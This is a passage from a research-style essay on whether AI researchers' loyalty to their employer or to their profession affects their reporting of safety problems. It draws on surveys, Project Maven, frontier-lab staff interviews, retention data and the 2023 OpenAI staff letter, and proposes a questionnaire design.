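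Their views on publishing are better evidence of the discipline's standards. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed account of their methods, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference on this between academia and industry. Respondents were less strict about sharing other parts of the work. Only 22 percent said researchers must share the trained model every time, compared with 84 percent for a high-level description of the methods. If managers omitted a researcher's finding from a safety report, she could reasonably say that most of her peers, including those in companies, believe in reporting results.

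She could not say that they believe in it unconditionally, because 59 percent agreed in the same survey that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of a paper before publishing it. The questions were also about research papers, not safety reports for commercial products, and a manager could argue that the norm was never meant to cover such reports.

About 68 percent of respondents said the field should prioritize safety more than it did, up from 49 percent in the 2016 survey. The later survey defined safety differently, which may explain some of the rise.

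Academic and industry respondents also had broadly similar views on military work. Their views would probably differ more if working for a company made researchers more willing to accept whatever companies do. But where someone works is a poor measure of how attached they are to their employer. People partly choose employers whose work they can accept, and a researcher can disapprove of weapons in general while being devoted to a company that doesn't make any.

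### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse the enormous amount of video its drones recorded. Google was to supply AI to pick out images for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). Google's role became public in March 2018. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones", BGR reported. Many employees were more worried about how the military would use the analysis, since better analysis could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

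Google employees wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to cancel the Pentagon A.I. project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by early April, when Shane and Wakabayashi's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* appeared in the *New York Times*.

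In May about a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the Software Ethics Casebook. More than a thousand AI researchers signed a separate open letter asking Google to end the contract. Google then decided not to renew it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the employees' protest. The two letters, the resignations and the press coverage all came within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

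The objections to the project showed loyalty to both employer and profession. The employees appealed partly to Google's own interests and values, warning that the project would "irreparably damage" its image and conflict with its motto, "Don't Be Evil", as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Gouldner's "dedicated" locals would argue the same way, by holding the organization to its stated values. The outside letter came from the wider research community while the decision was still open, whereas the BART engineers got their professional societies' support only after they had lost their jobs.

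The employees also objected internally first, in a letter to the chief executive that was still circulating among staff when the *Times* reported on it. Presumably someone gave it to a reporter. Signers may not have intended to go to the press, so the 3,100 signatures measure only internal objection. The number of employees who reported externally is unknown.

### From 31 percent to a dozen people

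Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the signatories at "not quite 5%" of the workforce, which implies a workforce of a little over 62,000. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017, and the signatories were about 4 percent of that number. The dozen who resigned were about 0.02 percent of either total. Even if all of them had signed the letter, only about one signatory in 260 resigned.

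A much smaller share of Google staff acted than the 31 percent of survey respondents who said they would resign or threaten to, partly because the two groups differ. Google's workforce includes salespeople, lawyers and data centre technicians, while everyone in the survey had published machine learning research. A fair comparison would include only Google's machine learning researchers, but there is no count of how many of them signed or left.

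But that alone cannot explain the difference. A dozen resignations would be 31 percent of a group of only 39 people, and Google employed far more machine learning researchers than that.

The other differences are harder to quantify. Maven analysed images for people to review and was not an autonomous weapon. It was more like the surveillance tools in the survey, which only 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed. An employee could consistently quit over a machine that chooses its own targets but stay at a company that labels drone footage. The 31 percent also includes threats to resign, while the dozen leaves out anyone who privately told a manager that she would go if the contract continued. Google dropped the contract soon after the first resignations, so an employee who had waited to see what the company did would have had no reason left to quit.

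Another problem is that the researchers answered in 2019, after the protest had succeeded. Most of them approved of the outcome: 38 percent strongly supported Google's decision, another 21 percent supported it, and 9 percent opposed it. People who have just watched a protest succeed may find it easier to imagine joining one. The researchers might have answered differently in February 2018, when nobody knew whether the protest would succeed.

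The comparison supports the claim that people sign letters far more readily than they resign, since about 260 Google employees signed for each one who left. It doesn't give a rate at which intentions turn into action. The difference between signing and resigning can be explained without a theory of loyalty, because people risk less by signing a letter than by leaving a job. It is weak evidence for the prediction that what people stand to lose matters more than either commitment, because nobody measured the commitments.

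Maven is also a weak guide to what happens when one person finds a fault in a model. The signatories objected to the purpose of a project the whole company had heard about, so they needed no private evidence, and punishing them would have meant punishing thousands of people. The researcher in the earlier example may be one of four people who know about the test result. To gather 3,000 signatures, she would first have to tell her colleagues something her managers want kept confidential.

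### Google's weapons policy after Maven

The employees got much of the policy they had asked for. In June 2018 Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas. In February 2025 it removed the list of uses it had promised to avoid.

The promise lasted less than seven years. An employee who joined and felt loyal to the company because of the promise would have found in 2025 that it had been withdrawn. An employer can't repeal a licensed profession's code, but machine learning researchers can appeal only to the opinions of their peers. In 2019, those peers strongly opposed autonomous weapons but were much more divided about other military work.

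### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, more recent survey of those opinions. The team, at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a public preprint site since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent is the share who started the survey. About 5.3 percent finished it, and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis.

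The sample is broader than the 2019 sample. It includes social scientists who study AI and researchers in other sciences who use it as a tool. About 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the other 23 percent, or roughly 980 people, worked in industry or government. Staff at frontier labs would be an unknown fraction of those 980.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents by sector. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. When asked what single thing worried them most, 7 percent of company respondents named hype, against 4 percent of other respondents, and 9 percent named jobs, against 7 percent. The sectors were close on other questions. 43 percent of industry researchers and 47 percent of academics thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their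 text or images. Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in academia and industry.

Only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Another 4 percent gave answers about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent and misinformation at 9 percent. The 97 percent who didn't name existential risk did not necessarily dismiss it, because each person named only their greatest worry.

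The spread of answers matters for reporting because the auditors in Taylor and Curtis's study were more willing to report violations they thought serious, and AI researchers disagree about which problems are the most serious. If a model breaks its safety rules late in a long conversation, one researcher might see the beginnings of a loss of control while another sees an ordinary bug, and many people in the field would agree with each of them.

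Respondents agreed more about responsibility, with two-thirds saying that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the world. This may not be the same sense of duty that made auditors more willing to report, because "the people who create AI systems" could mean the company, its executives or the whole industry, and a researcher can agree without feeling that she has to do anything herself. Nearly a quarter of the answers about worries concerned what users do with AI rather than what its makers do. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists look after the research and society looks after its uses. A researcher who thinks this way may feel less responsible for what happens after a launch.

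Respondents were much less keen on increasing government funding for military AI than for healthcare and education. This is consistent with the 2019 results, but the question was about public spending, so the answers don't show what respondents would do if their own employer signed a defence contract.

O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about loyalty to an employer or about reporting a problem. None of the 13 findings listed alongside *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the fuller report on the same survey, concerns either subject. The closest finding is that researchers worry about who sets the research agenda. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over it, though this need not be a complaint about their own employers.

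### What the answers leave out

These surveys measure what AI researchers think about their field and, in the 2019 case, what they expect they would do, but not their reasons. Three people could all say they would resign or threaten to if their company began building autonomous weapons, and the published results would not distinguish between them. One might believe the work violates the values of her discipline. Another might have joined because the company promised never to do it, so her threat comes from attachment to the company as she understood it. The third might have two offers from competitors and not mind moving.

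Psychologists already have questions that distinguish loyalty to an employer from loyalty to a profession. A future survey would still measure intentions, but it could include a few of Meyer and Allen's statements about the respondent's employer and occupation before the question about what they would do, and it could offer "resign" and "threaten to resign" as separate answers.

Finding out who actually reports problems would require surveying the same people again after a real dispute, which is much harder to do safely. Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy, and even in 2021 they withheld the individual answers because the field was small enough that someone might work out who had said what. If the answers also recorded how loyal each researcher felt and whether she had ever reported a problem outside the company, her employer would have a strong interest in identifying her.

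## Surveys and interviews of staff inside AI companies

Several groups have asked people who build AI and other software what problems they noticed at work and what stopped them from speaking up. They mostly described their own jobs, so their answers are more useful here than conference authors' guesses about what they would do if their employer built weapons. But most of the studies are small or hard to check, and no published result from them compares people's loyalties with what they reported.

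### Noticing a problem without being able to fix it

For her 2026 conference paper *Who Governs the Builders?*, Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organizations. They readily named problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to.

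The engineers described box-ticking compliance processes, pressure from deadlines and sales, and employers who rewarded speed over rigour. Vlasceanu said that raising concerns also hurt people professionally. Her paper calls the result "compliance theatre", in which an organization signals a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. Such a company could complete every section of a safety report and still leave out a fault that a researcher found ten days before launch.

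The university's announcement doesn't include the number of engineers interviewed, the recruitment method or the source of funding. Even a small set of interviews can reveal which obstacles exist. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, an earlier study, for example, drew more than 20 themes from 40 interviews. But interviews can't show how common the obstacles are, and Vlasceanu's team plans a larger survey to test the findings.

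People who explain why they did nothing have a reason to blame their employer. An engineer who didn't much care about an unfair decision is unlikely to tell an interviewer so. *Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, discusses excuses based on "the problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a system that each can blame someone else. It concludes from earlier studies that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a robust community where they could submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. Machine learning researchers review one another's papers, but they have no similar custom for reviewing a colleague's decision to keep quiet about a test result. Someone with strong professional loyalty may therefore have nobody in the profession to consult about such a decision.

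*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports findings that agree with Vlasceanu's. The study had 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, some of whom worked at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. The researchers let software engineers name their own ethical concerns, which included privacy and military work, instead of asking about a set principle such as fairness. Insecure personal circumstances and their organizations' incentives limited what the engineers could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve a concern. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need help building collective power more than help spotting problems.

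A year earlier, in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, Widder (2022) was more hopeful about what one engineer could do alone. He wrote that software engineers were in such demand that those whose concerns weren't addressed could change employers with little or no gap in work or loss of pay. That may be true for an engineer with savings and several offers, but not for one whose visa depends on her job.

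Widder ended that article by asking readers to fill in a ten-minute survey about ethics concerns. It isn't clear whether the 2023 paper used their answers, but people who finish an essay on AI ethics and then volunteer for a survey probably have more concerns than a typical engineer.

A survey of 421 developers probably depended less on volunteers of this kind, because a research firm, RIWI, ran it in 2024 for scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reported that more than half of the developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and that most would ignore the problem if their job put them in a compromising position. But a developer can regret a project years after it ends, when there is no longer anything to report.

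### What frontier-lab staff have told outsiders

Few of the people in those studies are likely to have worked at a frontier lab. But TIME reported that the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department and published in March 2024.

One person described a lab as lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their lab had too few measures to contain a system as capable as a human, although the lab expected that one might arrive soon. Many technical staff privately believed that their lab's security could not stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its models. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety evaluations by superficially changing a model to pass tests whose questions the lab already knew. These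 worries date from early 2024 and concern models and security measures the labs have since replaced.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of the employees feared they would lose their influence over key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Their concern resembles that of Hirschman's loyal members, who stay to argue from the inside, but it doesn't require affection for the company. A researcher might stay only because she thinks her replacement would be less careful.

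These employees had also taken their concerns outside their companies by talking to a government contractor. They would probably be counted as silent in a survey whose only question was "Have you ever blown the whistle?"

Gladstone did not seek a representative sample of employees. Harris described Gladstone as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who were not convinced that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. The interviews show that some lab staff had serious worries, but satisfied colleagues had little reason to contact Gladstone.

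The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. According to *AI Companies*, the nonprofit's campaign page urging labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, staff also suspected that a report would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. One person who was not well informed about the procedures wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken the training on internal whistleblowing.

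If that last account is accurate, an employee at that company could not even learn how to report a problem without her manager finding out. She might keep quiet or go straight to a regulator, however loyal she was. A researcher who saw only what she did could mistake her silence for loyalty or her report to the regulator for disloyalty.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and it used the findings to support a campaign. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI as lobbying companies in public and in private. The interviews may still be accurate, but employees who trust their company's reporting system have less reason to speak to a whistleblowing group, and AIWI chooses which quotations to publish. AIWI also notes that employees in other industries are often unaware of reporting channels, so the lack of awareness at AI companies may have little to do with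 AI.

### Verifying people who are anonymous

By June 2026 AIWI was inviting staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what keeps them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

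Anonymity makes it difficult to know whether a respondent works at a lab at all. AIWI tries to find out in four ways:

- It recruits through particular routes, so the way a person reaches the survey gives a first indication of who she is and where she works.
- It asks about trivial details that only someone working inside these companies should know.
- It monitors how people complete the survey and looks for inconsistent patterns of navigation.
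- After collecting the data, it removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith.

These checks should catch most bots and pranksters. They would do less to exclude a contractor or someone who left a lab last month, since both would know the trivia. They could also remove honest people, because an employee who is afraid of being recognized might give a vague job title, skip half the questions and change an answer, which could look like bad faith to whoever cleans the data.

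AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but says elsewhere on the page that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but the engineers it wants to reach are likely to notice the contradiction, and the most cautious may close the page.

AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, so that respondents cannot help or hurt their employer with their answers. This is a sensible precaution in a study of loyalty, because a devoted employee might otherwise give flattering answers about her company. It also means the published results may not show whether staff at one lab trust their reporting channels more than staff at another do.

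AIWI has promised a report, but no results could be found as of October 2026. The listed topics do not include professional or organizational commitment, so the results may explain why staff at the labs stay silent without showing whether loyalty plays a part.

### The 82 percent figure

In a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, October 2026). When asked why, 42 percent named fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity or vesting.

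Judging the 82 percent figure requires knowing how many people Movchan asked, how it found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. An "AI worker" could be a safety researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. Even a large survey would overstate the figure if people who had stayed silent were more likely to answer. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 workers had stayed silent. If 91 of them answered the survey and only 20 of the other 500 did, the result would be 82 percent instead of 50 percent.

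The question is also very broad. A worker who said nothing when she thought a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy counts the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. Someone who stayed quiet in a meeting may still have reported the problem, for example by writing to her manager that afternoon. And a person who kept quiet once is counted even if she raised concerns in twenty other meetings.

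The reasons are more interesting than the headline figure, although they have the same weaknesses. Fear of losing shares is a financial reason to stay, so it belongs with continuance commitment. Fear of an industry blacklist concerns the researcher's standing outside the company, which was supposed to protect her. If other labs would refuse to hire someone who speaks up, researchers who care more about working in the field would have more to lose by reporting. That would reverse the prediction that professional commitment raises reporting. The Movchan figures can't establish this, but a better survey could ask whether people fear their employer, their field or both.

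The table compares how these groups found their respondents and what each result can reasonably support.

| Study | Who answered | How they were found | Who ran or paid for it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Manchester interviews | AI and software engineers in several industries | Unknown | Part of a doctoral project; funder unknown | Which workplace obstacles exist |
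| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees | Probably volunteers, at least in part | University researchers | Which concerns and obstacles exist outside the large labs too |
| Oslo survey, in IT Brew | 421 software developers | Through a research firm | University of Oslo and Peace Research Institute Oslo scholars | That regret about projects is common |
| Gladstone AI, in TIME | More than 200 experts, some of them lab staff | Private conversations | US State Department | What some worried lab staff thought by early 2024 |
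| AIWI interviews | Current and former lab staff and contractors | Unknown | A campaigning nonprofit | Why some staff distrust internal channels |
| AIWI and Coventry survey | Staff of six companies | Targeted routes and an open web page | The same nonprofit, with a university | Nothing until results appear |
| Movchan survey, in Mousicos | "AI workers" | Unknown | A marketing agency | Questions worth asking again |

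### A questionnaire that would measure loyalty and reporting

A useful survey would need to ask about each loyalty separately, and then about particular events rather than general willingness to speak up. The draft below should take about ten minutes. Respondents would rate statements 1 to 6 from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and answer questions 7 to 11.

1. I care about what happens to this company, apart from what it pays me.
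2. I would feel I was letting people down if I left this company now.
3. Leaving within a year would cost me shares or pay that I could not replace.
4. Being a researcher in my field is an important part of who I am.
5. I owe it to other researchers to follow the field's standards, even when my employer does not ask me to.
6. I feel a strong loyalty to (a) my immediate team, (b) the company's stated mission, (c) the AI safety community.
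7. In the past 12 months, how many times did you find a problem at work that you thought could seriously harm people outside the company?
8. Think of the most serious one. How serious did you think it was, and how sure were you?
9. Whom did you tell, and in what order? (Nobody; a colleague; my manager; someone more senior, a compliance office, a safety committee or the board; a regulator or outside evaluator; a journalist or the public.)
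10. What happened to the problem, and what happened to you?
11. If you told nobody, or stopped before anyone fixed it, why? (Someone else had reported it; I was unsure; nobody would have acted; I feared for my job or shares; I feared for my reputation in the field; I did not want to hurt the company; I did not want to hurt my colleagues; I would have lost influence; I thought my contract forbade it.)

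A real survey would replace the first five statements with tested ones from the commitment scales, using several for each kind of commitment. Statement 3 is separate so that a researcher who stays for her shares is not counted as devoted. Statement 6 covers people whose main loyalty is to neither the profession nor the employer.

Without Question 7, a team that never found a serious fault would look the same in the survey as one that found several and kept quiet. Question 9 records the order because many people who report a problem outside their organization first raised it inside. AIWI cites a 2021 report to Congress by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which found that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first tried to raise the matter within their organizations. Beri and Baker found the same pattern among their whistleblowers.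 This questionnaire would also cover colleagues who stayed silent.

A survey should ask about loyalty before the events it covers. A researcher whose managers ignored her report may have felt devoted to the company until then, but a survey taken afterwards would record her as a disaffected employee who reports problems. Asking questions 1 to 6 one year and the rest the next would solve this. Each respondent could invent a code phrase to link her two sets of answers without giving her name, though some would forget the phrase and others would not trust it to keep them anonymous.

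### Who would answer, and what they would leave out

Even a survey with good questions can show a false link between loyalty and reporting if some people are more likely to answer than others. Suppose 400 lab employees have each found a serious problem. Half are strongly attached to their employer and half are not, and half of each group reported the problem, so loyalty made no difference. If four in ten of the unattached employees who reported answer the survey, because they are angry about how the company treated them, but only one in ten of everyone else does, the survey will show that 80% of unattached employees reported the problem, compared with 50% of attached employees.

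| | Reported and answered | Stayed silent and answered | Apparent reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly attached to employer | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Not strongly attached | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A survey in which aggrieved employees are overrepresented would seem to show that loyalty suppresses reporting. This bias is more likely if a whistleblowing nonprofit runs the survey than if a university does, because aggrieved employees have more reason to contact the nonprofit. If the company ran the survey itself, the bias might go the other way, with attached employees describing reports that ended well and unhappy employees refusing to take part.

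Fear of being identified would distort the answers of those who do take part. If only four people ran the test that found a fault, naming the company, the team and the month could identify the respondent. She can protect herself by not mentioning the problem. She has most reason to leave out a conversation with a journalist or regulator, particularly if she thinks it broke her contract, so the survey would miss more external reports than internal ones. Loyal employees might then appear to keep problems inside the company when they had only kept their external reports out of the survey.

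The survey could reduce the risk by not asking people to describe problems, making the employer's name optional and not publishing results for small groups. For the most sensitive question, whether someone took a problem outside the company, it could use a method called randomized response. Each person tosses a coin in private before answering. She answers yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell from a yes whether she took a problem outside.

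The researchers can still estimate the total. About 50 percent of respondents should get heads and say yes. If 60 percent say yes, the extra 10 points came from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of people took a concern outside the company. The privacy makes this estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be nearly 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 if everyone answered directly and honestly.

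Recruitment would be the hardest part. An open link attracts volunteers with a grievance, so it would be better to draw names at random from the bylines of company papers and write to those people outside their work accounts. But the University College London team, which also wrote to authors, could analyse responses from only 4.3 percent of those it invited. At that rate, 5,000 invitations to frontier-lab staff would bring in about 215 people. If one in five had found a serious problem, as in Oelrich's survey of suspected economic crime, only about 43 could answer questions about reporting one.

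With 43 people, the researchers could distinguish a correlation between loyalty and reporting from chance only if it was about 0.3 or stronger. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, they would need nearly 200 people who had found a problem. That would require almost 1,000 respondents and, at the same response rate, more than 22,000 invitations.

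## Job moves, and the 2023 threat by OpenAI staff to leave

AI researchers change jobs often. Records of their moves cover people who would never answer a survey about loyalty, but they almost never include the reason for a move.

Suppose a lab starts the year with 100 researchers and 20 leave during the year, 16 for other AI labs and four for work outside the field. The lab has kept 80 percent of its researchers and the field has kept 96 percent. People usually stay in the same occupation when they change employers, because their skills are worth most there, so the difference is weak evidence that the researchers care more about AI than about the company. The percentages would be the same whether the 16 moved for higher pay, for a different project, or because managers ignored a safety finding.

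The four who left the field are just as hard to interpret. One might have joined a regulator because she took the discipline's standards more seriously than her lab did, but a count that covers only AI labs would still record her as having left the field.

### Retention and flows at the frontier labs

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose database tracks more than 650 million professionals. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) describes the measure as the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says these employees were hired between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune (2025) instead describes the figures as retention among employees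 hired over the last two years, a different measure that would count someone hired last month as retained.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, whereas SignalFire's figures are for employees generally. Zeki compared how many people each company hired with how many left.

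| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The third column is based on the assumption that each company lost people at a steady rate. The imaginary lab that kept 80 percent of its people for one year would keep 64 percent for two, the same as Meta and well below Anthropic.

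Anthropic's 22 hires per departure partly reflect its fast growth. Its research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152 percent a year, according to Zeki. If it grew that fast in 2025, about seven people left for every 100 it had at the start of the year. OpenAI's figures work out at about 21 per 100, so Anthropic still looks better at keeping people. But the ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of how much people want to stay. With the same departures but DeepMind's growth rate of 27 percent, Anthropic would have made fewer than five hires per departure.

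SignalFire's retention figure for Anthropic has a similar problem. On the four-year vesting schedule common at technology start-ups, an employee finishing her second year still has half her shares to earn, and Anthropic's shares were becoming far more valuable. If she stays, her commitment could be any of Meyer and Allen's three kinds, and the retention figure can't distinguish between them.

Both data companies found people moving to Anthropic. SignalFire counted eight moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one in the other direction, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected when a fashionable start-up recruits from a larger company with many long-serving staff. In Zeki's data, 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, so at least 60 percent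 moved to another frontier AI company.

Three current and two former DeepMind staff also told Nolan why they and their colleagues were leaving. They named cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This account is close to what Glaser predicted for research organizations that turn towards applied work, but five people are too few to show how many left because of the move to products rather than for the shares.

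A researcher's career can also suggest loyalty to the field but not to an employer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined a start-up, Thinking Machines, the following February, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. When he left OpenAI, Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason, so his move to a company known for safety was not necessarily a protest.

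### What Meta's offers can show about money

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spent the summer of 2025 recruiting for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. He often personally made offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, said they had not received such bonuses.

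Offers like these could be a good test of loyalty, because someone who turns down several times her current pay must have another reason to stay. But there is no public list of who received offers, how large the offers were, and what each person did, so most of the evidence is what executives with a stake in the outcome chose to say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he would not match Meta's offers because this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway.

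He may have been right, but refusing an offer can cost less than it seems. Suppose a researcher has unvested shares worth $30 million and expects their value to quadruple by the time they vest. She then expects to lose nothing by refusing $100 million to leave, and she can tell her colleagues that she stayed for the mission.

Zeki's figures suggest that people leaving DeepMind did not always take the largest cash offer, since slightly more of them went to Anthropic than to Meta. But Anthropic could offer shares ahead of a stock market listing, so those who chose it may still have been motivated by money. Well-funded employers can also lose staff. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that several of its researchers were leaving the following January, at least one of them for OpenAI.

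### Studies that put a price on scientific freedom

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, separated pay from other motives by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers made to the same person. Some jobs in industry let scientists publish and follow their own research interests, while others don't. Comparing pay across different scientists would hide any salary they give up for this freedom, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom.

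In an invented example, every company wants to hire Ana. She has one offer of $120,000 from a company that would let her publish and another of $130,000 from one that would not. Ben has two offers of $90,000, both from companies that would not let him publish. Only Ana can choose to publish, and she would give up $10,000 to do so. But when all four offers are compared, the job with publishing appears to pay about $17,000 extra, because the three without it average about $103,000.

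Stern found this pattern in the real offers. Jobs with more science paid less when he compared offers made to the same person, even when he looked only at jobs outside universities. The result disappeared when he did not compare offers this way.

The lower pay suggests that many biologists valued taking part in science enough to accept less money for it. It doesn't show that they felt any duty to their discipline, because publishing also builds a reputation, and a scientist might accept less now to earn more later. A scientist might also give up $10,000 to publish her successes but be unwilling to give up anything to publish a fault in her employer's product.

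Researchers also differ before any employer could influence them. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about how much they wanted independence, publication, recognition from peers and basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry wanted these things less than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. If company researchers turn out to be less attached to their discipline than professors are, the difference may therefore come entirely from who chooses to work in industry.

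AI may have changed this sorting, because companies have most of the computing power needed to study the most capable models. A student who cares only about science could now choose a frontier lab for its resources.

These preferences can also change. Roach and Sauermann later followed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities, according to Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*. About 80 percent began with an interest in an academic career, and a third of those had lost it entirely three years later. A researcher's first job is therefore weak evidence of what she will want when she finds a safety problem several years into it.

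Stern's method would suit the AI labs well. Many researchers there have had competing offers, and a study could record the pay, publication rules and safety commitments attached to each offer, and which one the person took. It would show how much money people gave up for freedom to publish or for a company they thought more careful. Whoever ran the study would have to value unlisted shares the same way for everyone, which is harder than comparing biologists' salaries.

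### November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it would hire both men to run a new research group, and OpenAI's staff were signing a letter to the board. They wrote that they might leave for the new group, where Microsoft had promised them all jobs, unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. By Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors.

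Over 90 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, while about 4 or 5 percent of Google's workforce took the milder step of signing the letter about Project Maven. Almost nobody at OpenAI actually changed jobs, so a retention figure for the month of the threat would not reflect it.

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation for the threat, since the staff asked for him by name and many posted hearts in reply to his messages on social media. But three of the signatories had left OpenAI by the end of the following November: Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and then said that he deeply regretted it; Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; and Lilian Weng, a senior safety researcher. Although people can leave a leader they admire, these three signatures are weak evidence of lasting devotion to Altman.

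In the letter, staff also appealed to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. They accused the directors of undermining it and of having told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with it. Someone who cared only about the mission might have found that statement reasonable, since OpenAI's charter put humanity's interests above the company's. She would also have had to explain why Microsoft, an ordinary commercial company, was a better place to pursue the mission. She might have answered that the mission depended on keeping the team together, but that answer makes loyalty to the mission hard to distinguish from loyalty to colleagues.

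OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after his return. The sale gave long-serving staff a strong reason to sign, whatever they thought of him, but it explains the newer staff's signatures less well. Altman had put OpenAI's headcount at about 375 in January, so at least 325 of the signatories had joined during the year. Recent hires usually have few vested shares to sell, though they would still have wanted their future shares to be worth something.

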